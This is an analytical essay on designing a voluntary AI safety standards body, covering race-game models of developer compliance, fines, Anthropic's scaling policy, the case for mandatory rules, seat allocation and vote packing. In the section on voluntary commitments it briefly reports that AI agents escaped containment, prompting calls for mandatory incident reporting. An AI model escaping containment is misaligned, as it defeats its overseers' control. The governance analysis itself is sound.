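A temporary suspension of cooperation would have to last a long time to deter violations. With a two-period lag and a discount factor of 0.9, it would have to last at least three periods. If there is a 10 percent chance per period that the race ends, the minimum rises to four periods, and at 20 percent it rises to nine. Members would meet in each of those periods, and each time they would have good reason to end the suspension early. A delegate near the end of a term may care even less about the precedent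 that would set.

One reply is to let the injured members gain from the penalty. Suppose the cheat pays them a fine and everybody then returns to compliance. They now do better by collecting the money than by waiving it. The fine must be large enough to wipe out the profit from cheating. It must also be small enough that the offender would rather pay than leave the agreement and earn 1 per period from then on. With a two-period lag and a discount factor of 0.9, the range is:

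| Chance per period that the race ends | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Largest fine the offender would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 7.1 |

The range closes at about 21 percent, the same point at which the threat of permanent breakdown stops working. In this model, a fine can therefore deter everything that a permanent breakdown would, without members having to carry out a threat that hurts themselves. But a fine gives members a motive to accuse each other, so someone other than the recipients should decide whether a violation took place. The companies would also want legal advice first, since safety pacts between rivals carry antitrust risk. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) covers this risk.

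Founders can also make violations harder to forgive. A charter could impose the penalty automatically once auditors confirm a violation, and require a vote to waive it. In the 15-vote example body, if a waiver takes 12 votes, the four independent experts can block it even if every company and government institute supports it. They should probably not block every waiver, because auditors will make mistakes and a new standard will contain clauses that honest companies interpret differently.

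### How well the model fits AI developers

The payoffs in the two-developer model assume that both companies prefer a world where everybody complies to one where nobody does, which may be wrong. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. They earn 1.0 each if both are safe and 2.0 each if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival 0.6. Unsafe development also moves a company forward by 1.5 steps per round instead of 1. If they considered only one round, both companies would vote against a safety standard.

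*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which uses the same payoffs, shows how accumulated risk can change this. Over a whole race, two companies that are always safe can each expect a payoff of 59. Two that are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster in which they would lose everything. Two safe companies therefore do better than two unsafe ones only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent. A founder could ask prospective members to estimate that risk. If most of them put it at 2 percent, the main problem is that they don't want the standard, which better audits won't fix.

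Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result with a richer model. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither firm can improve on by changing its own conduct. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between. These results cover strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, but they find broadly similar limits for strategies that can also respond to past behaviour.

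Fudenberg and Koh's model also gives a rough estimate of how dangerous racing must be before both firms would do better by holding back. If profits would grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, joint restraint beats joint racing only if racing carries the equivalent of a constant disaster rate of at least 5 percent a year. The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Firms that also worried about harm to the public would hold back at lower levels of risk.

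A standing body could do the most good in the middle range. Either racing or restraint can sustain itself there, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the others. A common standard with regular audits gives each firm a reason to expect restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research, more patient firms and greater danger all favour restraint, so a body that shared safety research among its members might help them keep its other rules.

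Keeping to a standard is harder when developers are in unequal positions. In Fudenberg and Koh's pattern of restraint, the firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause. By contrast, a standard that slows both firms preserves the leader's advantage. The race experiment found that falling behind drives players towards unsafe development. Suppose compliance is worth only 2 to the lagging developer instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a two-period lag, the highest chance of a decisive lead at which it would still comply falls from 21 percent to 4 percent.

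A rival outside the body could take customers from every member that complies. Hassabis's plan would eventually bind foreign developers that sell in the United States. But Kahn points out that a government building a model for its own military would have no reason to comply, and its model could still endanger people everywhere.

Adding members creates another problem, because every member has to be patient enough to keep to the standard. If each company independently has a 90 percent chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are is 73 percent for three companies and 53 percent for six. This is one argument for starting the planned authority with only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, although doing so leaves more rivals outside.

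### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the best-known promise to hold back regardless of what competitors did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

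Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix adds commitments that aim to match the recommendations when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

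In the two-developer model, the old pledge was a promise to comply even if the rival cheated. The rival could then cheat in every period and collect 5 each time without losing the other developer's cooperation. A conditional pledge is closer to the strategy that sustains compliance, so Anthropic's argument has some merit. But conditional pledges work only if companies can see what the others are doing. Otherwise, each may wait for the others indefinitely. A standing body's audits and records could provide the confidence that Anthropic asks for in its appendix.

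A company can also rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions in less than five months after version 3.0, and it still includes the appendix on competitors. A rival deciding whether to rely on the policy would have to check it every few weeks, though frequent revision may well be sensible when the technology changes this fast. If such commitments were part of a common standard, at least one company could not change them alone.

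### Whether compliance has to be mandatory

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that voluntary restraint is not enough and proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of capability development. Even if most companies behaved safely, he wrote, "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei concluded that only a mandate can ensure that everyone complies.

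Anthropic's voluntary measures are weaker than those Amodei wants the law to require. He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. This would fit a company that is willing to wait longer if its rivals must too, but Anthropic could have other reasons for starting with a shorter wait.

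Still, the company has done more than the two-developer model predicts for a developer acting alone. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei explains such steps as part of a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates choose a company because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice too. In the model, this would lower a cheat's payoff after discovery. If that payoff were 0 instead of 1, the highest chance of a decisive lead that still allows compliance would rise from 21 to 30 percent. But candidates and customers can't punish cheating that they don't know about, so damage to reputation depends on detection as much as fines do.

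There is also a less flattering explanation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. A leader can pause more easily than a company trying to catch up. Both explanations could be true, and neither gives much reason to expect the same restraint from a company in third or fourth place.

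Voluntary promises have had some effect. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, lists safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published after making such commitments. But a framework takes little effort to publish, and each company writes its own. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the White House accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. After AI agents escaped containment this year, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said companies' voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting.

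In the two-developer model, if the chance of a decisive lead is 30 percent per period, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a two-period lag, only a fine of at least 8.2 deters cheating. An offender free to leave would pay no more than 5.4, so a voluntary body can't enforce its standard. A government can impose a large enough fine because a company that leaves the standards body still has to obey the law. This supports Amodei's case for a mandate when the race looks short. If the lead is likely to change hands for many years, a voluntary body could deter cheating with fines that its members would accept.

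A law doesn't ensure compliance by itself, though. Somebody has to detect violations, and if inspectors miss half of them, the fine has to be at least twice as large as it would if they caught every one. Governments can also be persuaded to be lenient. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), informal negotiations led the US government to lift, within weeks, both its June restrictions on Anthropic's models and a limit it had reportedly pressed OpenAI to accept. Those restrictions came from the executive branch, and a statute with a defined procedure would be harder to bargain away. Amodei asks for such a procedure for decisions to block a model.

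An American law may also be some way off. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. In the meantime, a voluntary body could develop the tests and audit methods that a law would need. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary body when Hassabis proposed it, but insisted on a clear and precise plan for moving to mandatory rules. Founders could put that plan in the charter, with a deadline for submitting the body's standards to legislators.

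## Choosing which groups get seats

Legislators who receive a draft standard from a voluntary body will want to know who voted for it. If only the largest developers did, legislators may suspect that the rule is weak, and smaller competitors may suspect that it was designed to be expensive to follow. Giving votes to other groups reduces some of this suspicion. But those groups have their own interests, and some of their members depend on developers for funding, access to models or future jobs.

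### What each group knows and wants

The table covers six groups, one more than the example body has. Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone can download and change them. There is little evidence yet about what each group adds to an AI standard, so the entries are judgements based on what the groups do.

| Group | What it knows | What it stands to gain | What the body loses without it |
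|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | How the newest models behave before release, and what safeguards cost | Rules that match its current practice or slow its rivals | Access to unreleased models, and compliance where it matters most |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | What a small safety team can manage, and what happens to models after download | Low fixed costs and exemptions | Warning that only the largest companies could afford a rule |
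| Deploying firms | How models fail in daily use | Safer products, with developers carrying the liability | Evidence from customers and many incident reports |
| Governments | Threats from hostile states and criminals, and what a law can enforce | National advantage as well as public safety | A route to mandatory rules |
| Independent experts | Test methods, and how several companies' models compare | Reputation, research access and sometimes a future job | People who can challenge a developer's technical claims |
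| Public-interest groups | Harm to people who never chose to use a model | Attention to jobs, privacy and inequality | Objections from those who bear the harm |

Leading and smaller developers need separate seats because the same rule can hurt one and help the other. A test that costs $5 million per model is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on training, but it could put a company with 40 staff out of business. FINRA, which regulates brokers, also reserves board seats by firm size. Its *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* assigns three of the ten industry seats to large firms, one to mid-size firms, three to small firms and three to particular kinds of business.

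Under FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation*, each size group elects its own governors from its own firms, so the large firms can't choose a friendly small firm to represent the others. FINRA measures size by the number of registered staff. Staff numbers would be a poor measure for AI, where a small team with enough computing power can train a dangerous model. A charter might instead group developers by the capability of their best model. It might also reserve one of the smaller developers' seats for a company that releases open-weight models. That company can't switch off a model after release, so a standard that relies on withdrawing access wouldn't work for its models.

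Deploying firms often have close ties to the developers that supply them. Some build their products on a single developer's model, and a cloud company may own shares in the developer whose models it sells. FINRA's by-laws presume that anyone with 20 percent or more of a firm's voting stock controls it, unless the evidence shows otherwise. Using the same test, the founder of a standards body could treat a cloud company that owns a quarter of a developer's voting stock as part of that developer, and refuse the cloud company a separate vote.

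Public-interest groups have no seats in the example body. Accounting offers a parallel, because investors use company accounts but don't prepare them. Shareholder Forum's *Financial Reporting and the Financial* (2020) argues that the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) and its international counterpart have ignored investors' needs when choosing what to work on, and recommends majority investor representation.

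In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose reserving seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments from the start. They expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept standards from a body that American companies fund. They also think the public would distrust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. They would set aside money to assess effects on rights such as privacy.

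In the example body, two of the three government seats could go to allied institutes, and public-interest groups could fill two of the four expert seats. That keeps the total at 15 votes, but leaves only two seats for technical specialists. If the founders add two seats instead, the companies hold 8 of 17 votes and lose the majority they had with 8 of 15. It would be best to add the seats before the body starts work, since the companies could fairly accuse the founders of packing it if the new voters arrived just before a contested vote.

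A drawback of wider membership is that a delegate who joined to talk about jobs may see little reason to spend a year on pathogen tests. The body could let that delegate skip the working group and still vote on the finished standard, but the delegate would then have to rely on other people's account of it.

### A majority for people outside the industry

American finance was slow to accept that outsiders should outnumber the industry on its boards. Stoltmann and Edwards, in *FINRA Governance Review*, recount that the New York Stock Exchange added three public members to a board of thirty during the Great Depression. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, agreed to a non-industry majority only after a scandal in which academics found that its members were colluding to widen the gap between buying and selling prices.

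FINRA's rules allow between 16 and 25 governors, and public governors must outnumber those from industry. The 2026 board has 12 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive, according to FINRA. If one public governor sided with the industry governors, the vote would be tied at 11 each and the chief executive would decide.

A lot therefore depends on who counts as public. Anyone who has been an officer or employee of a broker within the past year counts as industry. After a year away, they can take a public seat if they have no "material business relationship" with a broker, a phrase the by-laws don't define. Serving as a broker's independent director doesn't make someone an industry governor.

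Stoltmann and Edwards examined the board in 2017 and raised concerns about 5 of its 13 public governors. Their clearest case was the chairman, William Heyman, who had joined the predecessor's board in an industry seat. The association relabelled him "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006, although he worked for the same insurer throughout. Other public governors were directors of investment companies with subsidiaries that included brokers, and one governor owned about $1.3 million of shares in such a company.

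If all five had voted with the 10 industry governors, the industry would have had 15 of 24 votes, even though public governors held a majority of the seats. Stoltmann and Edwards present no voting records, so this may never have happened. They were also president and director of an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, which gave them an interest in a tougher FINRA. A FINRA spokeswoman replied in Financial Advisor's *PIABA Says Finra Governors Too Close To Member Firms* that every governor must serve "in an unbiased and objective manner". Still, people with long careers in finance have taken public seats. InvestmentNews' *Finra names new members to its board* introduced three new governors as "seasoned industry veterans", and two of them were public governors.

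FINRA's board also picks its own public governors, from names its nominating committee supplies. The Massachusetts securities regulator objected to this in 2007 and wanted investors' organisations and the Consumer Federation of America to help choose them. Anyone who adopts Demis Hassabis's idea of an independent majority for an AI body would also have to decide who chooses the independent members. Universities, national academies or foreign governments could each nominate an expert, with no involvement from the companies.

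A board with a public majority can still have a chair from the industry. FINRA (2026) announced that member firms had re-elected Scott Curtis, who chairs its board from an industry seat. This may not matter much at FINRA, whose rules limit the chair's power to presiding over meetings. It would matter more under rough consensus, which relies on the chair's judgement. The same worry has come up in telecommunications. Baron and Kanevskaia quote Christopher Krebs, a former US cybersecurity chief, warning that employees of Chinese companies in leadership posts might steer standards in their employers' favour.

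Nguyen and colleagues use the term "composition drift" for a slower change, in which public representatives acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from public priorities. This can happen even if the number of public seats stays the same.

FINRA's public majority has not satisfied its critics. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. The public majority may have prevented something worse, but there is no otherwise identical regulator without one to compare FINRA with.

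### Full-time members without other employers

FASB separates its members from the industry more completely by requiring them to work full time and cut ties with former employers. An AI body that did the same would stop its experts from consulting for a developer on the side. But it would have to pay them proper salaries, and an expert who came from a developer would gradually lose touch with current practice, which happens faster in AI than in accounting.

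People who leave an employer may still think much as they did there. *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2013) tested whether FASB members' careers predicted the standards they proposed. The study used 149 drafts that FASB published for comment between 1973 and 2007. It also used the biographies of all 39 people who sat on the board in that period and of the 41 commissioners of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FASB. For each draft, the study averaged the characteristics of the people then in office, such as years of service, previous work in auditing or finance, and political affiliation.

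Allen and Ramanna judged the drafts on relevance and reliability, which accountants often have to trade against each other. Relevant figures help somebody make a decision, and reliable figures are figures others can trust. For example, the current market price of an unusual asset is relevant to an investor, but somebody has to estimate it. The original purchase price is less useful but much easier to check.

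The ratings came from 908 comment letters by the largest audit firms. A letter scored higher the earlier it raised the concern that a draft would reduce reliability. If the concern first appeared at word 100 of a 1,000-word letter, the score was 0.9. A letter that never mentioned it scored 0. Allen and Ramanna scored mentions of gains in relevance the same way.

When more of the board came from investment banking or investment management, auditors tended to see its drafts as more relevant and less reliable. If the share of such members rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the score for lost reliability rose by 74 percent of its average and the score for added relevance by 73 percent. The average score for lost reliability was only 0.07, so the increase was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pattern arose partly because members from finance tended to propose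 fair-value methods, which record assets at their estimated current value.

A background in auditing had no predictive value. Boards with more donors to the Democratic Party showed the opposite pattern to boards with more financiers, and longer average service was associated with lower reliability, but neither result held when Allen and Ramanna analysed careers, length of service and politics together.

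The audit firms had their own reasons for liking or disliking a draft, such as the risk of being sued. Allen and Ramanna therefore had two experienced research assistants, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rate the drafts independently. The finance result held for the 126 drafts that had both kinds of rating. It also held when they left out each of the 39 members in turn, so no single member explains it.

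The study can't show that careers in finance caused the change. The board had no members from finance until about the mid-1990s, and by 2007 two of its seven members came from the industry. Finance was growing over the same years, which may have both put financiers on the board and created the demand for fair-value standards. The change wasn't necessarily bad, since many investors want current values. The study also has no comparison group of members who kept their old ties, so it can't measure how much difference cutting those ties made.

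The finding gives an AI body reason to ask where experts used to work as well as who pays them now. Four former employees of one developer could still agree with each other and their old colleagues about which risks are serious, even if all four had left for good. A charter could allow only one expert at a time who had worked for any one developer in the past five years.

### Separate money for writing standards

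Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's make-up can secure its independence, so they would also divide the money and separate three functions. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering body. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. For example, RAND, which has experience of classified research, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil and political rights.

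Credit rating agencies are a cautionary example because the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies to rate them, which undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would provide the neutral money. Writing standards costs much less than testing frontier models, so a government grant or a few foundations might cover it. But a government could threaten to withdraw its funding, and a foundation whose wealth is in AI shares would hardly be neutral.

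A compulsory levy is a possible second best. Applicants to FINRA must agree to pay whatever dues and assessments it sets. Under this rule, a developer could not cut its contribution because it disliked a draft, although it could still leave a voluntary body and stop paying. Nguyen and colleagues would presumably reject a levy to fund specifications, because the money would still come from AI companies. Where they accept company money, they want multi-year agreements covering both funding and access to models, including models in internal use, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either.

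The drafting budget also has to cover people's time. If it pays only for meetings and an editor, volunteers on company salaries will write most of the text. Telecommunications has had this problem on a large scale. 3GPP, which writes international standards for mobile networks, had 338 members in 2000, but only 62 joined any of the committees that drafted its specifications, according to *Collaboration and Networking in Cooperative Standard Setting* (Bar and Leiponen, 2009).

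Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, followed 44 active firms through 62 committees on radio networks between 2000 and 2003. Each committee needed at least four firms, which shared responsibility for the draft. Firms were more likely to join if they held patents in different fields from the firm that had proposed the project, and if they had fewer ties to it through other industry groups. They also preferred committees that gave them more indirect connections to other firms. Bar and Leiponen argue that firms use committees to exchange information and to benefit from research that complements their own.

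This is mildly encouraging for a mixed body, since companies may value partners who know different things. But in the 2009 version, the link with patents was no longer significant once the full analysis allowed for differences between projects. The study also measures who joined, not whether mixed committees wrote better or fairer standards.

Contacts outside the standards body can help too. An earlier study of 3GPP, *Competing through cooperation*, found that firms in outside technical consortia contributed more to new specifications. Once a firm was central to the committees, it could influence standards further by requesting changes. The leading AI developers already meet in the Frontier Model Forum and would probably have a similar advantage in a new body. Even with more than a quarter of the votes, the four experts in the example body could end up writing none of the text unless somebody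 paid for the weeks that drafting takes.

### Whether only developers know enough

Developers can reasonably object to giving outsiders so many votes. They train the models, see the models' behavior before anyone else, and know which safeguards work for millions of users. Even Nguyen and colleagues, who want to limit the industry's influence, accept that expertise has become concentrated in private companies. Outside testers get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, for one release at a time. Delegates who have never seen an unreleased model might vote for a test that measures nothing useful.

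This argument is stronger for some standards than for others. To set the capability level that triggers safeguards, a body has to decide how much risk the public should bear, and developers have no special authority on that question. Test procedures depend more on technical knowledge, but the science is unsettled for everyone. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale.

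Developers' knowledge is also a better reason to put them in working groups than to give them most of the votes. In a working group, they can explain why a proposed test fails without having the power to reject it alone. Companies may explain less if they can't control the result, so a charter could make access to their models a condition of membership. Developers already have some protection in the example body because they hold six of the 15 votes. If adoption takes 10 votes, they can block anything they all oppose.

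### When two experts take paid work

Suppose that a year after the example body starts, one of its four independent experts becomes a paid adviser to a leading developer, and a second takes a consulting contract with another developer. Both keep their seats. They may vote as before, but a cautious founder would count their votes with those of the companies that pay them.

| | At the start | Two experts take developers' money | Both leave, seats empty | Substitutes take over |
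|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and experts they pay | 6 of 15 (40%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 6 of 13 (46%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| The same, plus deploying firms | 8 of 15 (53%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Government institutes and other experts | 7 of 15 (47%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Under simple majority rule, developers and the two experts could now pass a standard without anybody else. At a threshold of 10, they would also need the two deploying firms, but nobody else. At a threshold of 12, the institutes and the other two experts could still block a proposal, but this would take four of their five votes, where previously it would have taken four of seven.

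FINRA's removal rule would not prevent this. Under FINRA's *Disqualification*, a governor's term ends if a majority of the other governors decide both that the governor no longer fits the category they were chosen for and that keeping them would break the board's rules on composition. Suppose the example body adopted this procedure, and its only rule on composition was that developers and people they pay must hold fewer than half the votes. The first expert's contract would bring that group to 7 of 15 votes, so that expert could stay. The second expert's contract would bring it to 8, and the other 14 members could then vote on removal. Removal would take 8 votes, but the institutes and the two unpaid experts have only 5, so they would need help from the companies that gained from the conflict.

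The SEC has a stricter rule for its own employees. According to Stoltmann and Edwards, SEC employees may not work for any company the agency regulates, even as directors. A charter for the example body could go a little further and forbid independent experts to accept pay, shares, research grants or a promise of future work from any company the standards cover. An expert who broke this rule would lose the seat automatically, whatever the balance of votes. If the facts were in dispute, someone outside the body, such as a retired judge, would decide.

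This rule would have removed both experts, but it needs a plan for filling their seats. With 13 votes left and the threshold still at 12, any two members could block a proposal. The three leading developers, who had been one vote short of a blocking minority, would then have enough votes to block any proposal. The same outside body that chooses the experts should therefore choose a substitute for each one in advance, who can take over on the same day.

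An expert could also vote with a future employer in mind. Banning experts from paid work for covered companies for a year or two after they leave would reduce the temptation, though some good candidates would refuse the seat. Bans based on past employment also shut out good candidates. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because he had once worked for Anthropic. Few people have tested frontier models without ever taking a developer's money, and a body that excluded anyone who had taken it might struggle to fill four seats.

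Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession with stable careers and its own conflict-of-interest rules, so that people don't treat it as a step toward a job with a developer. Until then, the example body would have to pay its experts enough to make up for the consulting work it forbids. Otherwise, only people with private means or a university willing to lend them out could afford to be independent.

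## Setting the rules for joining and for keeping a vote

A founder can divide the votes carefully and still lose control of them if the rules for joining are loose. Suppose the example body gave a vote to any AI company that paid a fee to join, and adopted proposals by a two-thirds majority. A proposal with 10 supporters out of 15 would just pass. If an opponent persuaded one friendly company to join, the supporters would have 10 of 16 votes, or 62.5 percent, and would lose. It takes more recruits to pass a proposal than to block one. A company with 8 of the 15 votes on its side would need six new allies to reach two-thirds.

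Giving each group a fixed number of votes makes recruiting new members much less useful. If the smaller developers share three votes and elect the companies that cast them, twenty new members might capture those three votes but no others.

Founders can admit anyone who pays the fee and accepts the rules, or only applicants who meet certain criteria. Open admission makes it easier to pack the body with allies, while criteria give existing members a way to keep out rivals. Founders also have to decide whether votes belong to people or to companies. Engineering bodies often give each person a vote in the hope that engineers will judge proposals on technical merit, but a company with 40 engineers in the room may then have 40 votes. A charter can also require members to attend, make newcomers wait before they vote, and provide for suspension and expulsion.

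### The steel companies' 230 recruits

The best-known case of packing concerned conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in a building. The US Supreme Court described the episode in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit and wanted the 1981 edition to approve it. One of the association's expert panels agreed, but a simple majority at the annual meeting could still reject the proposal.

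Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people. Allied Tube brought in 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees of divisions that sold no electrical products. The companies spent more than $100,000 on memberships and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke against plastic conduit. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members supported it by 390 to 164, or 70 percent.

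Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had evaded the rules without breaking them. Anyone could join and vote at the next meeting, and no rule stopped a company from paying for the memberships. A jury later put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, damages that US antitrust law triples, and the Supreme Court upheld Allied Tube's liability. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987, so the packed vote delayed full approval by six years.

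The association now lets people vote at its technical meeting only if they have been members for at least 180 days. This waiting period works if opponents learn of a proposal only a few months before the vote. It would be less effective for an AI standard that takes a year to draft, because a company that disliked the first draft could recruit allies in time for the final ballot.

A stricter charter could fix the list of voters on the day somebody proposes the project. Organisations that joined later could comment on that standard but not vote on it. But a developer could then reach the frontier in the meantime and have no vote on a rule that binds it. A founder could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for each project, after which the list reopens.

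### Countries that joined for one ballot

In 2007, national standards organisations voted on Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft's format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Microsoft had a lot to gain from approval because a competing format was already an international standard, and some governments were considering requiring such a standard for their documents. The ballot used the same two-thirds and one-quarter tests as an ordinary enquiry vote in JTC 1.

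A national organisation could become a participating member without a waiting period. About ten countries did so in the weeks before the ballot closed on 2 September, and most of them voted for the format.

Recruiting also took place within countries. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted in favour of the format. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part. The Swedish standards organisation annulled the result because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden did not vote for or against it.

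The ballot failed anyway. Of the 32 participating members that voted yes or no, 17 (53 percent) were in favour, and 26 percent of all votes were negative. After a week-long meeting on the comments, Microsoft's format passed in March 2008 with the support of 24 of 32 participating members.

The new members caused a different problem in SC 34, the subcommittee for document formats. At least half of its participating members had to return a ballot for the result to count. Some countries that had joined for the Microsoft vote had little interest in the subcommittee's other work and stopped voting. By October 2007, several ballots on unrelated subjects had failed because too few members replied.

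The rules had failed because they let newcomers vote at once and did too little to make members keep voting. Under ISO's current directives, a participating member that doesn't vote on its committee's main drafts first gets a reminder. If it gives no satisfactory answer, it becomes an observer and must wait 12 months before it can become a participating member again. The threat of losing its vote gives a country a reason to stay involved. To stop countries from joining just before a ballot, the body would also need a waiting period for new members.

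Attendance would matter even more in the example body. If a proposal needs 12 of 15 votes, four absent members block it just as four opponents would. The charter could suspend the vote of a member that missed two ballots in a row and restore it once the member had attended two meetings. It should also let delegates attend online, because small developers and charities can't send someone abroad every month.

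### The suspension of IEEE 802.20

IEEE is the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards. In the groups that write its network standards, engineers earned a vote by attending enough recent meetings. This rule would have stopped the steel companies, whose recruits attended only once. But a company could still get 20 votes by paying to send 20 employees and consultants for a year.

This became a problem in 802.20, a group set up to write a standard for mobile broadband. Qualcomm backed the leading proposal, and opponents complained that the chair favoured the company. Intel and Motorola filed appeals, arguing that they had not had enough time to prepare their own proposals. On 8 June 2006, IEEE's standards board suspended all the group's work until 1 October, after complaints about a lack of transparency and possible dominance.

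The board reorganised the group under new leaders, and in July 2007 IEEE replaced one vote per person with one vote per company or other organisation, so that a large employer could no longer multiply its votes. IEEE approved the finished standard in June 2008, two years after the suspension. A two-year dispute could harm an AI body far more, because the models that a draft was written for might no longer be in use by the time it was settled.

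One vote per company only works if the body knows which company each delegate represents. A consultant may name a one-person firm as their affiliation while a developer pays for all of their time. Delegates should declare who pays for their work in the body, and the body should count everyone paid by the same company as one member. It could use FINRA's presumption about who controls a firm to count a parent company and its subsidiaries as one member too.

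### Choosing by lot

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core standards, has no formal membership to elect its leaders, so a nominating committee chooses them. Under RFC 8713, the IETF's 2020 rules for this committee, the committee's chair draws the ten voting members at random from eligible volunteers. No more than two of the ten may have the same main employer. The method is public and uses numbers that nobody involved can control, such as lottery results, so anyone can check the draw.

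The original rules required volunteers to have attended three of the last five IETF meetings. A 2023 update made people eligible if they had attended online, recently chaired a working group or written at least two recent standards documents. An employer can still pay staff to meet these conditions, but it can't ensure that the draw picks them.

Suppose a company employs 40 of 100 volunteers. Without the cap, it would win a majority of the ten places about 15 percent of the time. The cap limits it to two.

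In the example body, a committee like this could choose the four independent experts. It could draw its own members from people who have published tests of frontier models, with no more than one person from each university or testing organisation. Drawing the experts themselves by lot would be riskier, because a group of only four could easily include nobody who understood biological risks.

### Suspending and expelling members

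A majority can also change the outcome of a vote by removing opponents. Suppose the example body requires 80 percent of the active votes, which is 12 when all 15 members can vote, and a proposal has 11 supporters and 4 opponents. If the body suspends two of the opponents, 13 active votes remain and the threshold falls to 11, so the proposal passes with the same 11 supporters.

The charter could prevent this by applying a suspension only to proposals made after the suspension begins. But the body would then need an exception for fraud, since a member that faked its test results shouldn't vote on the draft those results influenced. Someone outside the body should decide whether the exception applies.

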